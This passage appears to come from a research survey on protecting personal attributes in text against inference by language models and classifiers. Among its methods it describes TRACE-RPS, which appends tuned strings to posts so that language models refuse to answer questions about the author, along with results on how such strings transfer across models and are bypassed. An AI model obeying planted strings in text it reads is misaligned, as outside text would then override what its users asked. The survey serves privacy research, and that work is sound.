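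IDT did better than every other method on the reviews and the plays, but three others beat it on the essays. Protecting words needed for the wanted task mattered most for the plays. When Faustini and colleagues let the program change words that helped identify the play, its success rate fell from 68.1% to 54.8%. Removing this protection hardly affected the reviews, because swapping a word or two rarely turns a good review into a bad one. Existing attack programs that ignored the ratings also preserved about 99% of them.

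Keeping the original rating is a low standard for a rewritten review. IDT changed "I would certainly recommend parcel hero" to "I would certainly recommend parcel entertainer". The review is still favourable, but it no longer names the company the customer was apparently recommending. Human judges gave IDT's rewrites 3.80 out of 5 for grammar and fluency, compared with 4.16 for the originals.

The moderate success rates also make reversing the classifier's answers less useful to an attacker. The target classifier was right about gender for 73% of the original reviews. If IDT changes 45% of those correct answers, the classifier is still right about 40% of the time. An attacker who reversed its answers would then be right about 60% of the time, which is worse than the 73% achieved on the original reviews.

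### Attackers that have trained on altered text

A classifier trained on altered texts labelled with their authors' true attributes can learn that apparently female writing often comes from men, even if the attacker never thinks of reversing its guesses.

Li and colleagues tested a version of this by adding altered texts to the classifier's training data and then running Adv4SG against the retrained classifier. Adv4SG still fooled it about gender on 89.87% of the blog texts, compared with 88.61% before retraining. For age, the success rate fell from 82.28% to 75.95%. They conclude that retraining hardly helps the attacker, but in this test Adv4SG could search for new changes that fooled the retrained classifier. People do not get that chance with posts they have already published, and an attacker can train a new classifier at any time.

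Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's*, tested what happens when the attacker moves last. They studied authorship instead of attributes, with 100 posts from each of 15 bloggers, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. They disguised the posts with two programs. DS-PAN applies fixed rules, such as replacing words and expanding contractions. Mutant-X, like Adv4SG, searches for changes that mislead a classifier. The table gives the attacker's accuracy in per cent.

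| Attacker trained on | Original posts | Posts altered by DS-PAN | Posts altered by Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 76.7 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| DS-PAN posts | 57.3 | 68.6 | 57.3 |
| Mutant-X posts | 72.0 | 48.5 | 75.7 |
| DS-PAN and Mutant-X posts | 68.3 | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| All three | 66.3 | 61.2 | 68.8 |

Mutant-X lowered the static attacker's accuracy by 32.4 points, but training the attacker on Mutant-X's output restored 31.4 of them. DS-PAN's protection held up better, with the attacker regaining 17.9 of the 26 points it had lost. Zhai and colleagues suggest this is because DS-PAN changes more of the text, which also damages its meaning more.

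When the attacker trained on a mixture of original posts and the output of both programs, it still identified the authors of 61% to 69% of the posts in each group, without being told which program a blogger had used. Training on the wrong program's output helped against Mutant-X but not against DS-PAN, where the accuracy of 48.5% was slightly below the static attacker's. A new program that no attacker has seen may therefore work for a while.

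### Wrong and unsure, or wrong and confident

Language models have made misdirection more flexible because a program can prompt them to create a particular false impression instead of searching for words that mislead a classifier. IncogniText, which Frikha and colleagues introduced in 2024, picks a false value for the attribute and has a language model rewrite the text to suggest it, so a woman's comment might read as if a man had written it.

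Paudel, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Sanitization or Deception?*, object to counting such a result as privacy. In their example, a user writes "We've been blessed with our first baby child", which suggests an age of 25 to 30. A rewrite that leaves out "first baby child" could fit anyone from 25 to 40. If the rewrite instead says "Glad to have a child during my senior mid-term examination", the attacker will confidently infer an age of 20 to 22. Both rewrites make the attacker less likely to be right, but only the first leaves the attacker unsure.

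They use two measures to separate these outcomes. For each topic of conversation, let g be the probability that the attacker's best guess from the topic alone is correct. Let a be the attacker's accuracy after reading the texts, and c the average confidence it reports. The first measure, empirical average objective leakage (E-AOL), is the average of log₂(a/g) over all topics. The second, empirical average confidence boost (E-ACB), is the average of log₂(c/g). The researchers write −log₂ g as a separate term, the min-entropy, which expresses the attacker's uncertainty before it reads the texts.

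A score of 0 means that reading the text made the attacker no more accurate, or no more confident, than knowing the topic. A score of 1 means twice as accurate or confident. The following invented results are for an attribute with two equally likely values, so g is 0.5:

| Outcome | Accuracy | Confidence | E-AOL | E-ACB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text reveals the attribute | 90% | 90% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
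| The rewrite hides it | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| The rewrite misleads a confident attacker | 10% | 90% | −2.32 | 0.85 |
| The rewrite misleads an unsure attacker | 10% | 50% | −2.32 | 0 |

Under Paudel and colleagues' definition, the last row counts as privacy because the attacker is neither right nor confident. But an attacker that learned how often it was wrong could reverse its answers and be right 90% of the time. The two measures can therefore detect false beliefs, but not whether an attacker could undo the rewrite.

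In one experiment, three language models rewrote synthetic Reddit-style comments, first to hide the author's income, gender, age or relationship status, and then to mislead an attacker, Llama 3.3 70B, about it. The rewrites meant to hide an attribute significantly lowered both the attacker's accuracy and its confidence. The rewrites meant to mislead lowered its accuracy further, but left it more confident than the rewrites meant to hide did.

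When Llama 3.3 or GPT-4.1 rewrote the texts, the attacker was in most cases not significantly less confident about the misleading versions than about the originals. The researchers interpret some of these results as a significant increase in confidence, but they tested only for a decrease. With DeepSeek-R1 32B, a smaller model, confidence fell significantly for income, gender and age, so that model was less able to mislead the attacker. The confidence figures are the attacking model's own ratings, which may be unreliable.

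The results also expose a weakness in embedding similarity, a common measure of usefulness. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and attribute, the misleading rewrites were more similar to the originals by this measure than the rewrites that hid the attribute. But an LLM judge scored the misleading rewrites lower for meaning and readability in 10 of the 12. This is probably because a rewrite can mislead by changing a few words, such as "husband" to "wife", while hiding the attribute may require rewording much more of the text. Embedding similarity gives little weight to whether those few words are now false.

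### Whether to mislead

One argument for misdirection is that hiding an attribute has a limited effect when it has only two values. An attacker who learns nothing about gender will still guess right about half the time, and an advertiser or stalker may act on the guess. Misdirection can make the guess wrong more than half the time. It may also protect people who do not use it. Li and colleagues imagine a Facebook feature that lets users change the age their posts suggest, and expect widespread use to make attackers less certain. Anyone could then plausibly deny what a post seemed to reveal.

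How well misleading rewrites work depends on how many people use them. Suppose a randomly chosen share q of writers mislead the attacker perfectly about an attribute with two equally common values, while everyone else's text reveals the truth. An attacker who believes the texts is right with probability 1 − q, and one who reverses every answer is right with probability q. If a quarter of the writers mislead, the attacker can be right 75% of the time, as in the coin-flip survey. If half of them do, the attacker can do no better than chance, and if all of them do, reversing every answer is always right.

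Deniability therefore requires that the attacker cannot tell who is misleading it. A program could ensure this by randomly choosing which value to suggest, with the true value as likely as any other. Half of the users would then still appear as they are, but no attacker could know which half. The program would also have to choose only once for each user, because if it misled the attacker in a random quarter of someone's posts, most of the posts would still suggest the true value.

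Misdirection can cause harm when somebody believes the false value. Paudel and colleagues mention employment screening, as well as health services and financial products aimed at particular ages. A user who appears to be 20 might miss information meant for 30-year-olds and never find out why. Friends and strangers also read the posts, so the blogger whose "wife" became a "crush" has told them something untrue. Misdirection is even harder for a data holder to justify, because anyone who later studies the corpus would draw false conclusions about the people in it.

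### Making a language model decline

A language model can also refuse to make the inference. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) combine refusal with rewriting in TRACE-RPS, a system they describe in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. TRACE builds on Staab and colleagues' loop of attacking and rewriting. It also gives the rewriting model the words that an attacking model weights most heavily, along with the attacker's step-by-step reasoning from them. RPS adds to the post a short string that makes a language model likely to decline when somebody asks it about the author.

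The table gives the attacker's accuracy in per cent on synthetic comments, with GPT-4o as the rewriting model.

| Attacker | Original | Cues edited | Cues edited and string added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7 | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 | 18.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 7B version | 49.7 | 18.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 26.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4 | 23.8 | – |

The accuracies below 5% are calculated by counting every refusal as a failure for the attacker. If the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses, its accuracy in these three tests is 13% to 14%. The researchers tuned the string using the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words. The providers of GPT-4o and Gemini do not fully disclose these probabilities, so the results for those two models come from editing the cues alone. On a second set of synthetic comments, the two models still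 guessed correctly 34% to 35% of the time after the same editing.

Editing at least partly hides information from every reader, whereas the string only affects how certain models respond. A person reading the post can ignore the string, and the classifiers that A4NT and Adv4SG tried to fool always give an answer. Yan and colleagues found that a string tuned on one model often worked on related ones, and that strings tuned on several Llama models together also worked on two newer versions. Such strings may still fail on a model trained to ignore them.

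The researchers also tested attackers who suspected that a post contained such a string, using posts whose cues were unedited. Cutting off the last few characters raised Llama 2's accuracy from 1.7% to 27.4%, but Llama 3.1's only from 0 to 0.8%. Having GPT-4o clean the posts first raised Llama 2's accuracy to 23.6% and Llama 3.1's to 33.9%. Both models still did much worse than on the original posts. But an attacker with access to GPT-4o has little reason to pass its cleaned text to a much weaker model, because GPT-4o itself was right 71.2% of the time on unprotected posts.

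Qwen2.5 7B often named an attribute even after starting to refuse, so for this model the researchers tuned the string to suggest a particular wrong value instead. That lowered its accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%, or to 4.4% when they also edited the cues. For gender, the wrong value is always the opposite one, so an attacker who recognised the method could reverse the answer.

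## Rewriting text for a stated use

A data holder often knows how a text will be used before altering it. A hospital may want case notes to train a diagnostic model, and a recruitment site may want biographies to train a program that sorts people by occupation. Some recent methods take this purpose as an input, so they can keep the details the task requires and alter others more freely.

### Why similarity is a poor guide to usefulness

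Suppose a case note reads "The patient, a 62-year-old retired welder, has had a cough for three weeks", and researchers want to study illness by occupation. Changing "welder" to "worker" keeps 12 of the 13 words but makes the note useless to them. The rewrite "An older man who used to join metal for a living keeps coughing" shares almost no words with the original but still gives the occupation. ROUGE and similar measures would score the first rewrite far higher.

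The same thing happens in experiments. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, compared five ways of altering Reddit-style posts. Microsoft's masking tool had the highest ROUGE score (0.957) and by far the lowest readability (0.371). Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Text Anonymization*, asked seven people from their own organisation to judge rewritten biographies and chatbot prompts. In 87% of their judgments, they said that text rewritten by a method called RUPTA still served its purpose, but in only 57% did they say that it kept the original's main meaning.

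### Privacy first, then the task

RUPTA adds a task to the loop of attacking and rewriting that Staab and colleagues introduced. Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models*, built it from three components, each of them a language model:

1. The privacy evaluator makes K guesses at the fact to hide, such as a person's name. If the true answer is among them, its rank becomes the draft's privacy score, and the evaluator explains which clues gave it away. Otherwise the draft gets the top score, K + 1.
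2. The utility evaluator receives the draft and the correct label for the task, such as the person's occupation, and rates how well the text supports that label.
3. The optimiser writes the next draft, using the evaluator's explanation and the scores of all earlier drafts.

Draft a counts as better than draft b if

P(a) > P(b), or P(a) = P(b) and U(a) > U(b),

where P is the privacy score and U the utility score. The optimiser therefore works only on removing clues until privacy reaches K + 1, and then tries to make the text more useful without lowering privacy again. K determines how much privacy is enough. At K = 1, the attacker's first guess has to be wrong, while at K = 10 the truth must be missing from ten guesses.

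Yang and colleagues tested RUPTA on celebrity biographies, where it had to hide the name, and on the PersonalReddit collection of comments, where it had to hide attributes such as gender and location. In both cases the stated use was predicting the person's occupation, with a classifier trained on unaltered text. All the methods below used GPT-4 except masking and the last one.

| Method | Celebrities identified (%) | Their occupation predicted (%) | Reddit attributes inferred (%) | Commenters' occupation predicted (%) |
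|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 100 | 99.6 | 49.8 | 58.5 |
| Microsoft masking | 78.2 | 92.5 | 45.9 | 57.0 |
| Replacing details with general terms | 73.2 | 93.0 | 44.1 | 56.9 |
| Adversarial anonymization | 52.9 | 92.0 | 35.4 | 21.3 |
| RUPTA | 52.7 | 96.0 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| RUPTA, with the open model Mixtral as optimiser | 67.8 | 96.2 | 35.3 | 43.5 |

On the biographies, RUPTA protected identity as well as adversarial anonymization did and lost only half as much accuracy on occupation, but the attacker still identified more than half of the celebrities. On the Reddit comments, adversarial anonymization removed most of the evidence about occupation because it had no instruction to keep any. RUPTA with Mixtral kept twice as much at the same level of privacy, but it still lost 26% of the accuracy on occupation while reducing the attacker's success by 29%. Hiding a celebrity's name while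 keeping the profession is probably easier than hiding personal attributes in a Reddit comment while keeping the occupation, because a biography mentions the profession many times. In a Reddit comment, a single remark about work may be the only evidence of the job and may also reveal other attributes.

RUPTA needs the true personal fact and the correct label for every text. A data holder with good records can supply both, but the method does not suit an unlabelled archive. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed an attacker whose abilities stay the same, whereas real attackers improve.

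### Searching for the right instructions

People wrote RUPTA's instructions by hand, and the method works only for tasks that sort texts into categories. Loiseau and colleagues instead let a program search for instructions that suit each dataset. It starts with a single sentence asking for an anonymized version of the text, and then repeats these steps:

1. A language model on the data holder's own computers rewrites a few texts under the current instruction.
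2. An evaluator scores the results for privacy and utility.
3. The local model reads the scores and proposes a revised instruction.
4. If the revision does better on the same texts, the program tests it on a validation set and adds it to a pool. It drops any instruction that another one beats on both measures.

At first the feedback is just the average of the two scores. Once progress stalls, the program adds details such as what the attacker guessed and why. The search uses 222 labelled examples for each task and at most 1,500 model runs.

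Loiseau and colleagues tried this on five kinds of text, each with its own measures:

| Texts | Privacy score | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity biographies | Attacker's three guesses miss the name | Occupation predicted correctly |
| SynthPAI comments | Attacker infers the attribute wrongly | Words shared with the original (ROUGE) |
| European court cases | Share of marked passages masked | Similarity of meaning |
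| Prompts to ChatGPT | Share of personal details removed | Quality of the chatbot's answer |
| Medical exam cases | Distance from the original writing style | Exam question answered correctly |

They compared the instructions they found against a masking program, DP-Prompt, adversarial anonymization, handwritten instructions and, for the biographies, RUPTA. Each cell below gives privacy, then utility, in per cent. The local model is Qwen3-30B, which has 30 billion parameters.

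| Texts | Original | Qwen3, first instruction | Qwen3, instruction found | GPT-5, handwritten instruction | GPT-5, adversarial anonymization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 6 / 100 | 64 / 100 | 66 / 100 | 64 / 100 | 78 / 92 |
| Comments | 0 / 100 | 13 / 92 | 23 / 94 | 18 / 88 | 64 / 58 |
| Court cases | 0 / 100 | 36 / 54 | 92 / 56 | 99 / 49 | 60 / 43 |
| Prompts | 6 / 99 | 82 / 72 | 98 / 79 | 99 / 73 | 94 / 46 |
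| Exam cases | 0 / 64 | 4 / 59 | 25 / 46 | 11 / 46 | 24 / 46 |

With equal weight on privacy and utility, the smaller local model beats GPT-5 given handwritten instructions on all five tasks, though only narrowly on the biographies and court cases. This helps data holders who cannot send private text to OpenAI. The biggest improvement is on the court cases, in the share of marked passages masked, but Oh and colleagues showed that a reader can still infer most of the personal information after nearly all such passages are removed. On the comments, where privacy is tested by having an attacker try to infer attributes, the attacker still succeeds 77% of the time. Adversarial anonymization with GPT-5 lowers that to 36% but keeps far fewer of the original words.

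Equal weighting can also reward changing the text very little. Unaltered exam cases average 32 points, and the best instruction found for Qwen3 raises the average to only 35. But the search produces several instructions that balance privacy and utility differently, so a data holder can choose a stricter one without searching again.

A good rewrite may need to change very little. In one of the comments, the writer mentions cooking ahead for busy "uni days", which reveals a university education. Qwen3 replaced "uni days" with "weekdays", and the attacker failed to infer this. Gemma 3 wrote "school days" and Mistral Small wrote "academic days", and the attacker succeeded both times, although both models changed more of the comment than Qwen3.

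### Keeping what the writer meant to say

A post on a forum has no label to predict. It is useful if it still does what its writer wanted, such as giving advice or asking for sympathy. IntentAnony, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, removes only the clues that this purpose does not require. A language model

1. rates how strongly the text expresses each of five intents: self-expression, social interaction, showing professional skills, sharing information and disclosing something sensitive;
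2. infers the author's attributes and quotes the words behind each inference;
3. decides how precisely the text may still reveal each attribute, given those intents;
4. rewrites only the quoted words that reveal more than this.

In one example, a 62-year-old engineer in Oslo advises other people to try something new together at the weekend. The methods treated the clues differently:

| Original | Microsoft masking | Adversarial anonymization | RUPTA | IntentAnony |
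|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | masked | this city | the city | the city |
| brown cheese | brown cheese | cheese | some snacks | our favorite cheese |
| Viking Ship Museum | masked | a local museum | a museum | a nearby museum |
| my university days | my university days | a while back | a long time ago | my earlier days |
| we | we | we | I | we |

The masking tool left in the mention of brown cheese, a Norwegian speciality, but blanked out the word "weekend". IntentAnony kept the mention of the couple and the friendly tone, which suit advice about doing things together. If somebody had asked what to see in Oslo, the reply would have needed the museum's name, so the method should have kept it.

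Shen and colleagues ran all the rewriting methods below on DeepSeek-V3.2, which also served as attacker and judge.

| Method | Attacker's accuracy, PersonalReddit | Utility | Attacker's accuracy, SynthPAI | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.650 | 1.000 | 0.607 | 1.000 |
| Microsoft masking | 0.411 | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.807 |
| Adversarial anonymization | 0.365 | 0.789 | 0.334 | 0.721 |
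| RUPTA | 0.417 | 0.840 | 0.474 | 0.846 |
| IntentAnony | 0.353 | 0.923 | 0.410 | 0.923 |

IntentAnony has the best relative gain on both collections, 0.379 and 0.247. But the utility score includes BLEU and ROUGE, which the method prompts the model to keep as high as possible. If utility is the average of just the judge's ratings for meaning, readability and freedom from invented content, IntentAnony still leads on PersonalReddit, with a relative gain of 0.44 against 0.38 for adversarial anonymization. On SynthPAI it falls behind, with 0.30 against 0.39.

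Ten people rated 100 texts from each collection on a scale from 1 to 10. They gave IntentAnony and adversarial anonymization similar scores for protecting privacy (7.48 and 7.50), but scored IntentAnony higher for keeping the meaning and intent (7.53 against 6.74) and for sounding natural (7.96 against 6.82). Adversarial anonymization also uses 2.8 times as many tokens as IntentAnony. Shen and colleagues removed texts with unclear intent before the tests, so the results may not hold for posts whose purpose is harder to recognise.

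### True but less specific

Readers of a court judgment or medical record need its statements to be true. Some masking tools fill the gaps with invented details of the same type, which read well but may mislead. Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks*, replace each detail with a broader term that still covers it. Their program, INTACT, works in two stages:

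1. A language model lists five replacements for the detail, from the most specific to the most general.
2. The same model reads the whole edited document with each replacement in place and tries to guess the original. The program keeps the most specific replacement for which every guess is wrong. If none passes, it uses a category label such as "LOCATION".

In the paper's example, the candidate replacements for "Catholic" range from "Christian" to "believer in a particular faith". The program chose "monotheist" because the model could not guess "Catholic" from it. Similarly, "Oslo" might become "a Nordic capital". But there are only five sovereign Nordic capitals, so an attacker with five guesses could name them all, and the program would need something broader, such as "a European city". INTACT replaces names and case numbers with numbered labels instead of generalising them.

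During the test, details the program has not yet processed stay at their most specific replacement. The attacker therefore sees at least as much as the final document will reveal, which makes the test cautious. But the attacker was Mistral 7B, and a stronger model might guess details that it missed.

Pilán and colleagues applied the method to the court cases in their earlier benchmark. To measure the risk, they trained a classifier on background documents about a group of people and had it match each altered case to a person. Its success rate was less than one percentage point higher than when they deleted the details completely, and the text kept more of its content. Human annotators had already marked the details to replace, so this result does not include the errors a program would make in finding them.

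Their utility score is the average similarity between each phrase and its replacement, weighted by the phrase's share of the document's information. The score is the same whatever the task, so if the only phrase a researcher needs carries 5% of the information in a case, losing it completely lowers the score by only 0.05.

### Rewritten records or a synthetic corpus

A data holder who only wants to train a model may not need a version of each record. It can use private texts as seeds for new ones and release those instead. Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, tried this with Reddit posts about poverty and homelessness. Their system, RPSG, works as follows:

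1. It masks obvious identifiers in a private post and writes five short summaries with the same sentiment.
2. It picks one summary by its similarity to the post, after adding random noise to the similarity scores.
3. A language model expands the summary into a realistic post and then rephrases the result.
4. The system discards new posts that are too close to the private ones, or that a model trained on the synthetic text finds too easy to predict.

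Ma and Rajtmajer compared the synthetic posts with RUPTA's rewrites, using Microsoft's Phi-4 model for both. They trained a small language model on each set of texts and measured how well it predicted the next word. They also ran three membership attacks, which use the trained model to infer whether a particular private post was among the sources.

| | RUPTA's rewrites | Synthetic posts |
|---|---|---|
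| Next word predicted correctly (%) | 37.0 | 33.2 |
| Perplexity | 17.4 | 23.3 |
| Same sentiment as the source (%) | 90.8 | 92.1 |
| First membership attack (AUROC) | 0.784 | 0.541 |
| Second membership attack (AUROC) | 0.286 | 0.509 |
| Third membership attack (AUROC) | 0.640 | 0.500 |

The rewrites are better training material, but they make it easier to tell whose posts the data holder used. The second attack on the rewrites has an AUROC of 0.714 when its answers are reversed.

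The protection of the synthetic posts depends heavily on the last filter. Without it, the first attack on the Phi-4 posts had an AUROC of 1.0 and the other two had 0, so all three separated the sources perfectly once the scores of the last two were reversed. Ma and Rajtmajer tuned the filter separately for each model and warn that small adjustments can change the attack results. The formal guarantee adds little protection here because it covers only the choice among the five summaries, which the system writes from the private post without any noise. The comparison in the table used no noise at all.

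One post shows what each approach keeps. The writer and her twin sister, both 25, are homeless in Los Angeles County with the sister's autistic daughter, after falling behind on rent of $2,200. RUPTA's version describes two siblings in their mid-20s and a niece with special needs, in a major Californian city, with a rent of around $2,000. This version is still accurate, but somebody who knows the family would probably recognise it. The synthetic post removes the city, the ages and the amount. It also changes the family, with the two sisters now caring for twins and for "our daughter, who has autism", and describes them as both homeless and struggling to pay rent every month. The synthetic post could still be used to train a model on how people write about poverty, but a researcher counting family types would get false data.

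Ma and Rajtmajer did not test either version of the corpus against an attacker who tries to infer attributes. The synthetic post still mentions sisters, twins, autism and homelessness, so a good score against membership attacks doesn't mean that the text hides such facts. They also point out that an attacker might combine rare details from many synthetic posts to reconstruct a person's profile, but they did not test this.

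### When the attribute is the task

All these methods assume that rewriting a text can remove the attribute and keep the information needed for the task. This assumption often fails for medical questions, because a patient's age and sex can be evidence for the diagnosis. Forceful vomiting after every feed suggests a particular blockage of the stomach in a four-week-old boy, but not in a 40-year-old man.

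For the exam cases, Loiseau and colleagues' search found an instruction that has Qwen3 replace age, gender, ethnicity and location with general terms while keeping every fact that the diagnosis depends on. Accuracy on the exam questions fell from 64.0% with the original texts to 45.9% with the rewrites. The missing ages and sexes may not explain the whole fall, because the instruction also required at least three changes of style in every text. The privacy score for this task measured only writing style, not how well the rewrites hid age or sex.

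A simple calculation shows why better instructions cannot remove the conflict. Suppose that cases divide equally between two diseases, and that 90% of patients with the first are women and 90% of those with the second are men. If a doctor can tell the disease from the text with accuracy a, an attacker can make the same diagnosis and guess the sex from it. As long as the errors in diagnosis are unrelated to sex, the attacker is right with probability

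0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a.

A text that makes the diagnosis certain lets the attacker guess the sex correctly 90% of the time. If the attacker is held to 60%, the doctor can be right at most 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If the task is to predict the attribute itself, the doctor and the attacker want the same answer, so any rewrite that helps one helps the other equally. The hiring models may have lost some of their accuracy on callbacks for the same reason.

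A less precise value helps when the task does not need the exact one. "A boy a few weeks old" supports the diagnosis as well as a date of birth does and fits far more patients. Grötzner and Tippe, in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, built a system that generalises confidential details in a prompt before it goes to an outside language model, for example by changing "Project Titan" to "a strategic internal initiative". They report that it neutralised 90% of the risks from trade secrets, compared with less than 5% for pattern-matching tools. But they found that strong privacy and a useful answer were incompatible for technical questions that depend on specific identifiers. An engineer who asks what a company's internal error code means has to include the code, because "a technical fault" does not identify the error.

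## Rewriting by ordinary users and their writing assistants

Few people have access to the systems described so far. Someone who wants to hide a personal detail usually edits a post by hand or asks a chatbot to do it. Many more people let a writing assistant polish their text without thinking about privacy, which can also change what an attacker infers.

### What people expect a model to infer

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, recruited 240 adults in the United States, more than three quarters of whom used AI chatbots at least a few times a week. The researchers chose 32 short SynthPAI comments, four for each of eight attributes, and preferred comments that revealed only one attribute. Each participant received four of them. For each comment, the participant

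1. rated how likely a language model was to infer each of the eight attributes, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely";
2. learned which attribute the model could infer, and said how concerning this was;
3. rewrote the comment to hide that attribute while keeping the meaning.

Participants rated the right attribute "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time. Random guessing would score 40%, because two of the five possible answers count as correct. Participants did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% recognised the attribute in all four comments, and 14% missed it every time. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

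This measure ignores false alarms, so someone who rated everything "very likely" would score 100%. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated

score = ½ · (t + n/7),

where t is 1 if the participant recognised the right attribute and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of the other seven attributes rated unlikely. The average was 0.58, compared with 0.40 for random ratings. But a participant who answered "very likely" every time, or "very unlikely" every time, would score 0.50, so 0.58 is less impressive than it looks.

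After learning what the model could infer, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four comments, and 28% were not concerned about any. Participants might have worried more about their own comments.

### Finding the cue that matters

The researchers then had a language model try to infer the attribute from each rewrite. For comparison, they gave ChatGPT the same task with a simple prompt and ran the comments through Rescriber, a privacy tool described in *Rescriber* (2024). This browser extension highlights personal details in a message before the user sends it to ChatGPT. The user chooses which details to replace with a placeholder or a more general term, and the extension can restore the originals in ChatGPT's reply.

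| Rewritten by | Inference blocked (%) |
|---|---|
| Participants | 27.6 |
| ChatGPT | 50.0 |
| Rescriber, placeholders | 24.0 |
| Rescriber, general terms | 12.0 |

Rescriber's figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it detected anything. Counting the rest as failures lowers the figures to about 19% and 9%. Its designers meant it to remove explicit details, so it was unlikely to remove indirect clues. ChatGPT's 50% is imprecise because the test used only 32 different comments.

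The participants and ChatGPT were told which attribute to hide. In everyday use, people would first have to notice the risk, which the participants did only about half the time.

From the comment "MBA felt right; doors opened career-wise & personally!", the model inferred that the author had a master's degree in business administration. One participant blocked the inference by replacing "MBA" with "Getting my degree". Another deleted "career-wise" but kept "MBA", and the model still inferred the degree. An edit works only if it removes the words the model relied on. Even the successful edit reveals that the author has a degree, but not which one.

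Some comments contain several such cues. One described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT replaced only the palace's name, using "a famous palace" instead, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant hid the city by calling the palace a "local ghost story spot", describing the monarch as a man and dropping "ornate".

The researchers also classified the strategies in 124 of the participants' rewrites. Some rewrites used more than one.

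| Strategy | Share of rewrites (%) | Successful in this sample (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 59.7 | 36.5 |
| Deleting words | 33.1 | 63.4 |
| Using more general terms | 19.4 | 66.7 |
| Adding ambiguity | 11.3 | 71.4 |
| Misdirection | 9.7 | 58.3 |

These figures overstate how often rewrites succeed in general, because the researchers tried to include equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful rewrites. If exactly half of the sample succeeded, adjusting to the overall success rate of 27.6% gives about 18% for paraphrasing and 35% to 49% for the other strategies. Paraphrasing was the most popular strategy and the least effective, because new wording often leaves the clue in place. It can still work when the clue is a single word. One participant hid that the author came from Jerusalem by changing "shakshuka" to "tomato and egg dish".

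Wang and colleagues measured the loss of meaning with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. Most rewrites scored above 0.9 and none fell below 0.8, so the researchers conclude that hiding an attribute often removes little meaning. Their own examples cast doubt on this. In one successful rewrite, a complaint that every hidden spot downtown was already on Instagram became "People on social media know a lot of places". This rewrite keeps little of the original, yet it must have scored at least 0.8.

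The researchers recommend software that finds the revealing cue, then either rewrites it or shows it to the user. Staab and colleagues' loop of attacking and rewriting already finds and rewrites such cues.

### Polishing makes texts more alike

Writing assistants can hide attributes by accident. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) studied this, and the work appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Its data came from seven datasets, with more than 880,000 texts in total according to SCIMEX's news summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026). The study used about 778,000 of these texts (Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts) only to track changes in style over time.

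For each text, the researchers averaged five measures of vocabulary and sentence structure into a complexity score. The variance of these scores fell after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 in all three sources, although it had already been falling among the abstracts. Because such a trend may have several causes, the researchers also ran an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, in response to requests such as "Rephrase the following text".

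Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, summarise the resulting fall in variance as 21% to 50%. Nine of the twelve results in the main comparison are within that range. Of the other three, two were smaller falls of 16% and 18%, and one was a 23% rise in the variance of the abstracts when Llama 3 corrected their grammar.

### How well classifiers still predicted personal traits

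The other four datasets include information about the people whose words they contain. The gender, age and party data cover 710 members of the US Congress, with speeches from a collection spanning 1873 to 2017. Personality scores come from 2,348 students who wrote essays, empathy scores from 57 people who responded to news stories, and moral values from 2,691 Facebook users. The evidence on gender and age therefore comes from politicians rather than ordinary users.

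Sourati and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on the original texts and tested them on both the originals and the polished versions. The table gives their average F1. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows how much of the classifiers' advantage over guessing remained after polishing.

| Trait | Original | Polished | Guessing | Advantage kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
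| Age group (four groups) | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 15 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 64 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 58 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 61 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 53 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 48 |

The classifiers had only a modest advantage over guessing to begin with, so the falls of five to nine points mean that polishing removed between a third and a half of that advantage for most traits. The researchers included only classifiers that beat guessing on the original texts, which probably exaggerates the falls slightly.

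Predictions got worse after polishing with all three language models. Llama 3 caused the largest falls, but its differences from Gemini (p = 0.076) and GPT-3.5 (p = 0.072) were not statistically significant. The wording of the request made more difference than the choice of model. The exception was one moral value, how much authors cared about protecting others from harm, which classifiers predicted slightly better after polishing (F1 rose from 0.619 to 0.648). The researchers suggest this is because developers train language models to be helpful and to avoid harmful language.

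### Lost information or an outdated classifier

Sourati and colleagues did not retrain their classifiers on polished text, so their results describe static attackers. The classifiers may have failed because polishing removed the information, or because it put the information in a form they had not been trained to recognize.

The pattern of errors suggests that the second explanation accounts for part of the fall. After polishing, the classifiers more often labelled authors as older, male and Democratic. A classifier that labels nearly everyone a Democrat gets a low F1 even if it still gives Democrats higher scores than Republicans. An attacker could recover some accuracy just by raising the score required for that label.

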